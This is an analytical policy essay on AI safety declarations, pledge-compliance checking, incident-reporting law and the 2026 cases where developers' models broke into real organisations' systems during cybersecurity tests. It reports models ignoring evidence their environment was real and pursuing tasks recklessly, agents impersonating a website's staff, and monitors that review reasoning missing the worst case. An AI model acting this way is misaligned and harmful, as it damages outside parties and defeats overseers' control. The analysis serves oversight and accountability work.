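The Seoul commitments require a company not to develop or release a model whose risks it cannot reduce enough, while the Paris Declaration requires it to be able to shut down a model that is already running. A developer needs both safeguards, because a model that passes every test may still go wrong after customers connect it to their email and bank accounts.

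### Whether more signatories mean weaker wording

One would expect a declaration with more signatories to be weaker, since each additional government may object to another sentence. The two extremes in the table support this. The New Delhi Declaration has by far the most signatories and the weakest verb, "recognize". The Paris Declaration has the fewest governments of any joint declaration, and its signatories "commit" to several things that outsiders could check, such as a public repository of test results.

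Between these extremes, the pattern is much less regular:

- In Seoul, 27 ministers produced a more detailed text than ten leaders had the day before. The ministers named agentic capabilities and set a target date, and the leaders did neither. Ministers and their officials usually work on details, so the level of the meeting may have mattered more than its size.
- The Call for Control has only 20 countries, all of which wanted stronger control of AI, but the leaders "call for" action and promise none of their own.
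- Bletchley had 28 countries, including the United States and China, and its wording on control is clearer than that of the next two summits' declarations. It was the first of these texts, and governments had less experience of how others might use the wording against them.
- China's initiative has no known supporters besides China, and it is still vague. Drafters who hope to attract many governments may choose weak wording before anyone has objected.

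The verbs alone can also mislead. "Will keep addressing", from Paris in 2025, sounds firmer than Bletchley's "resolve", but it concerns only information integrity. The ASEAN and Japanese ministers "commit to" several things that require no action. The link between wide membership and weak texts is clearer when one compares what the signatories would have to do, though Bletchley and the Call for Control remain exceptions.

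Of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control in September 2026, 16 had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February, including Australia, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The declaration does not contain the word "risk", whereas the Call asks for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. Part of the reason for the change is that AI systems had broken into real systems in the meantime. But several of these governments had already supported stronger wording on control at Bletchley or Seoul, so the New Delhi text can hardly be a full statement of what they wanted.

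Mild wording can in turn attract signatures. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated nine days before the New Delhi text was adopted. The draft is almost identical to the final version, but has the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries. It was already a revised version, so governments had probably removed anything they strongly disliked. Those that decided later knew that the text would place no burden on them.

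### The dispute over the New Delhi text

Critics of the New Delhi Declaration objected that it was too general to protect the public, and the wording supports them. The endorsers recognise that security is important, but they do not promise to require it, to investigate failures or to tell one another about them. If an agent emptied a pensioner's bank account after reading a malicious web page, the pensioner could not point to any commitment in the declaration that a government or company had broken.

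The organisers argued that both the United States and China would sign a text with general wording. In Paris a year earlier, the United States and the United Kingdom had not signed. A strict text without the United States and China would cover few of the most capable models. For many of the other endorsers, affordable access to AI was also more urgent than the behaviour of frontier models. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes sharing AI's benefits widely as the central idea of the text.

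The organisers were probably right that they could not have had both signatures and strong wording in 2026. The strongest evidence against them is that the same two governments accepted wording about control and potentially "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley. But American policy changed after 2023, and the refusal in Paris suggests that similar wording might have lost India the American signature. Even the APEC Outlook, which both countries accepted nine months after New Delhi, is only slightly more specific about safety.

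The lack of any next step is harder to defend. A government could have accepted general wording about security and still agreed to report on it a year later, as APEC's members did for their statement on jobs. The New Delhi endorsers "look forward to continued cooperation" but set no date for it and assigned nobody to turn the text's general statements into more specific promises.

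## Checking whether the commitments are kept

Hardly any of the multilateral texts on AI appoint anyone to check whether the commitments are kept, so outsiders have to do it using public documents. Researchers have checked several earlier AI pledges this way. A series of break-ins by AI models in 2026 is harder to check this way, because the developers themselves learned of most of them months after they happened.

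### A procedure for one clause

The six questions used earlier show how much a clause requires. To find out whether a signatory has done it, a reader can take five steps:

1. Turn the clause into an act that an outsider could observe. "Promote trust" might become "publish test results". If no observable act fits the wording, nobody can check the clause.
2. Name the evidence that would show the act. Doing this before the search makes it harder to accept whatever turns up.
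3. Look for that evidence, in the signatory's own language as well as in English, and save a dated copy. Companies often move or rewrite their web pages.
4. Record what nobody outside can see.
5. Give a verdict and date it. The verdict can be "kept", "partly kept", "not kept" or "cannot tell".

The table applies these steps to one promise from the Seoul summit and one from the Paris Declaration.

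| Step | Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Paris, 2026: build shutdown mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Observable act | The company publishes a framework by February 2025 | The company shows an outsider that it can stop a model |
| Evidence | A dated document with risk thresholds | A drill report with the time from the order to the model's last action |
| Where to look | The company's website and web archives | Safety reports, and evaluators who have access |
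| What outsiders cannot see | Whether staff follow the framework | Whether the mechanism works, unless the company lets someone test it |
| Verdict | Not kept by 8 of 20 companies (November 2025) | Cannot tell (December 2026) |

The count of eight comes from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) and includes all three Chinese signatories. These breaches are easy to identify because the companies promised to publish a document, and failing to publish it breaks the commitment. A promise to build a shutdown mechanism is harder to check, because a company may have built a good one without saying so.

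### How companies scored on earlier pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies made these pledges to a single government, so they are not multilateral, but they cover many of the same topics as the later international texts.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They checked each indicator against each company's own public documents up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team then settled the rest. The team attributes many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

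The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The individual indicators are more useful than these totals:

- All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum that shares information, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with a government. Anyone who checks the Paris promises on alerts should therefore count alerts sent, since joining a forum is easy.
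- The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half of the companies made no such content and mostly got full marks automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.
- The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes work out at 17%.

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. A company might guard its weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough evidence to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more too. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, since a company may have done the same things before it signed.

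Two studies from late 2025 cover the Seoul commitments. One is the count of missing frameworks. The other, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published as promised. It used 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. The scores were low, partly because the criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades. The researchers also found the frameworks' wording too vague for outsiders to determine whether companies had kept to them.

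All of this evidence predates the 2026 break-ins. The four companies whose models later entered outside systems (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) had each scored at least 67% on the White House pledges. Those scores measured what the companies had published, and none of the 30 indicators covered whether a test environment was sealed. The frameworks may also have changed. The Californian broadcaster KQED reported a warning from the Future of Life Institute that many frontier developers were quietly retreating from safety commitments. A company can turn a breach into compliance by weakening its framework, so it is worth saving the original version.

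### How governments scored on G7 pledges

The G7 Research Group, a network of volunteers based at the University of Toronto, has published yearly reports since 1996 on whether governments keep their summit promises. The latest, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), covers 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Each member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The average was +0.61, which the group converts to 80%.

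Two of the 20 commitments are explicitly about AI. One was to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. Six members complied fully, and Japan and the United States complied partly, so the average score was +0.75, or 88%. The other, on using AI in energy systems and supply chains, also scored 88%. The conversion to percentages is generous, because a government that only partly kept every promise would still receive 50%. Comparing the G7's 80% with the companies' 53% is therefore misleading, since Wang and colleagues gave no partial credit. They also accepted only companies' own documents, while the G7 analysts use media reports as well.

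Neither AI commitment is about safety. *G7 France* (Scott) counts 70 commitments on digital technology from the 2025 summit, of which about 47 (just over 67%) concerned AI. But *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) reports that frontier models were mostly absent from the leaders' discussions. The high scores show that governments tend to keep promises to fund and promote AI, but not whether they would keep a promise to restrict it.

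### What developers publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* examines products rather than commitments. It uses public documents, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025, to look for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents. Eight of the facts concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%) were empty.

| What the researchers looked for | Result for the 30 agents |
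|---|---|
| A safety policy or framework | 15 refer to one, and 10 have none documented |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 have one |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 disclose none |
| Testing by a third party | 3 document it, and 23 give no information |
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 document one |
| Telling others by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 have no documented practice |

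The four safety reports on agents came from only three developers. OpenAI published reports on two products, and Anthropic and Google published one each. Other developers relied on reports about the underlying model, which leave out the scaffold and tools.

The Paris pledge concerns the developer's ability to stop a model. The stop controls in the table are for users, so their presence in 20 agents is not evidence that any developer could keep the pledge. Four of the agents without these controls work autonomously and have no documented way to be stopped. For the guesthouse in Lisbon, the most useful finding may be that only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary browsers.

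The researchers did not test the agents, so an empty entry means only that they found nothing public. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, with substantive comments on just four agents. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information on what agents could do and little on their safety. The two editions used different criteria, so comparing them does not show whether disclosure has improved. Many of the developers never promised to publish anything, so they broke no commitment by not publishing.

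### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible and had done this during an internal security test. Anthropic then searched its records for similar incidents and found that its models had also entered real organisations' systems. Meta and Google later confirmed such incidents.

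The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases had a common cause. The models were doing exercises from an outside testing company, Irregular, in which they had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. They were not supposed to have internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it to them, and they entered real systems.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
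|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | September |
| Meta, one incident | Not stated | Probably late July | 5 August |
| Google, three incidents | May 2026 | Late July | 18 September |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except for one it could not at first reach. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusion, whereas Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. A checking system that relies on complaints from victims would have missed at least two of Anthropic's cases.

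Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The company told Fortune (2026) that it would issue a "full retrospective". Anyone can check whether that document has been published.

Google contacted the affected organisations but told the public only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the events (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). By then Google had known for about seven weeks. It had considered public disclosure unnecessary, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Google's model did stop when it detected that it had reached real companies.

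In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after its researchers concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that their surroundings were real and were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed the worst case with clearer signs that it was not a simulation, the model still persisted, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

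The number of incidents also rose, from three to four. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some that had internet access. After finding the fourth incident among the missed runs, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anyone reaching a verdict on 30 July would have counted three incidents and blamed the setup, so a verdict should include its date.

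### Which commitments applied at the time

The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration did not yet exist when the break-ins happened. Several older commitments did:

- All four companies had made the Seoul commitments, which do not require them to tell anyone about incidents. Security tests are one way to assess a model's risks, as the commitments require, so the models broke out during work of a kind the companies had pledged to do. It is hard to tell from outside whether any model crossed its developer's own threshold.
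- Under the White House commitments, the four were to share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Anthropic's public reports fit this well. In the statement that Sabin quotes, Google mentions the affected organisations but no government, so the verdict for Google is "cannot tell". The commitments were also to last only until regulation covered the same issues, and a company could argue that California's new law had replaced part of them.
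- Anthropic and Google had filed reports under the Hiroshima process, which does not require companies to announce particular incidents.
- EU law already required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it is unclear whether these break-ins were serious enough.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, looked like the best fit, since it requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why even OpenAI's case arguably fell outside it. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its own developer, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same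 definition.

A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The site adds that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either. So the companies had no clear duty to report, even in their home state. On the public evidence, they mostly kept promises that did not require public disclosure.

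### What the Paris pledges would have changed

The shutdown pledge would have applied to these tests, because it covers internal use. But Anthropic could already stop its models, and did so on the day it found signs of trouble. The runs had lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so the company would have had enough time to intervene earlier if it had been monitoring them in real time. In the Paris Declaration, the developers recognise the importance of such monitoring but do not commit to it.

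Monitoring would not have fully solved the problem either. Anthropic later tested several new monitors on the records of its incidents. Those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because they relied on that reasoning and classified the environment as simulated.

Alerts could have made more difference, as the summer's events show. A public disclosure by OpenAI on 21 July led Anthropic to start its review two days later. Anthropic then told Irregular, which says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. OpenAI's disclosure helped uncover incidents at three other companies within about two weeks.

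According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May. The Paris signatories mention "precursor signals", and an alert about them in May might have led the other companies to check their test environments two months sooner. The alert would have come too late to prevent Anthropic's incident in January or the first of those in April, but the affected organisations could have secured their systems earlier.

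The Paris Declaration would not have required that alert, and neither Google nor Meta has signed it. The pledge could have changed the outcome only if it had set a deadline, used a definition that included near misses, and been signed by both companies.

### Reports that the public cannot read

Secrecy would limit outside checks even if the reporting laws were broader. Developers send their incident reports to California confidentially, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. State lawmakers and the governor may see them, possibly without details that companies regard as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will start producing its own report on the incidents in 2027. Until then, outsiders will not be able to tell whether a company has reported everything on time.

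Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, stating what they did for each commitment and, ideally, what they would not have done otherwise. One objection is that details about security can help attackers. Another is that candid companies attract the most criticism, as Arnold and Llerena also note. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports to government. That would protect candid companies and still inform regulators, but nobody could use an anonymous report to check whether a particular company had kept its commitments.

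Some evidence is independent of the companies. The research organisation Transluce collects traces of agents on the public internet in its *Incident Investigations*. In October its volunteers described a pattern of searches in newspaper archives but could not identify the model or its operator, which is the problem that agent identity is meant to solve. The same month, agents in a third-party test probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI published the details in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

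### No agreed definition of an incident

The OECD's public incident monitor has two entries for the break-in by Meta's AI model. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies it as harm to property and disruption of operations. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that it caused no damage. AI software writes these summaries and they are not the OECD's official view, but two government officials could disagree in the same way.

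A definition based on escape would also miss some cases. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model had not escaped.

Arnold and Llerena would have developers report events based on what can be learned from them, even if nobody was hurt. These would be unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as hacking, and failures of safeguards, and regulators could revise the list as they learned more. California's emergency office objects that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern is reasonable, because trivial reports could overwhelm a small office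 and take engineers away from containing the problem. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would accept a short notice first and a full report later, with regular summaries for less urgent events. This would probably keep reporting manageable, but it would not settle how unexpected an event must be to be reported, and companies would still make that judgment first.

### Nobody with a right to inspect

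Outside investigators have examined the 2026 incidents only on terms that the companies accepted. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, study 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The two groups agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the problem. Anthropic gave METR broader terms, which included records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed staff to share confidential information. That agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

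*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outside reviewers regularly check whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews. The reviews would fill the biggest gap in the Seoul commitments, which is that outsiders can read a company's framework but can't see whether staff follow it. But reviewers can only check a company against its own framework, so a company with a vague one would pass easily. A company that chooses and pays its reviewer may also prefer a lenient one.

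Mandatory audits would answer part of that objection. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that required yearly third-party audits and a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after critics called the risks hypothetical. That criticism is much harder to defend now. OpenAI, which opposed the bill, wants California to strengthen the weaker law that followed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Some opponents still have a fair point about who should regulate. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, prefers a federal institute, and a single state is badly placed to handle national security.

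An audit in California would not help a regulator in Portugal unless the results were shared. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have agreed with them on how to protect it. Authorities could use such agreements to compare what a company told each of them, without waiting for a new international body. Companies may object that sharing information more widely makes leaks more likely. To limit that risk, authorities could start by sharing only the date of an incident, the model involved and the safeguard that failed, which would be enough to reveal that a company had reported the incident to one government and not another.
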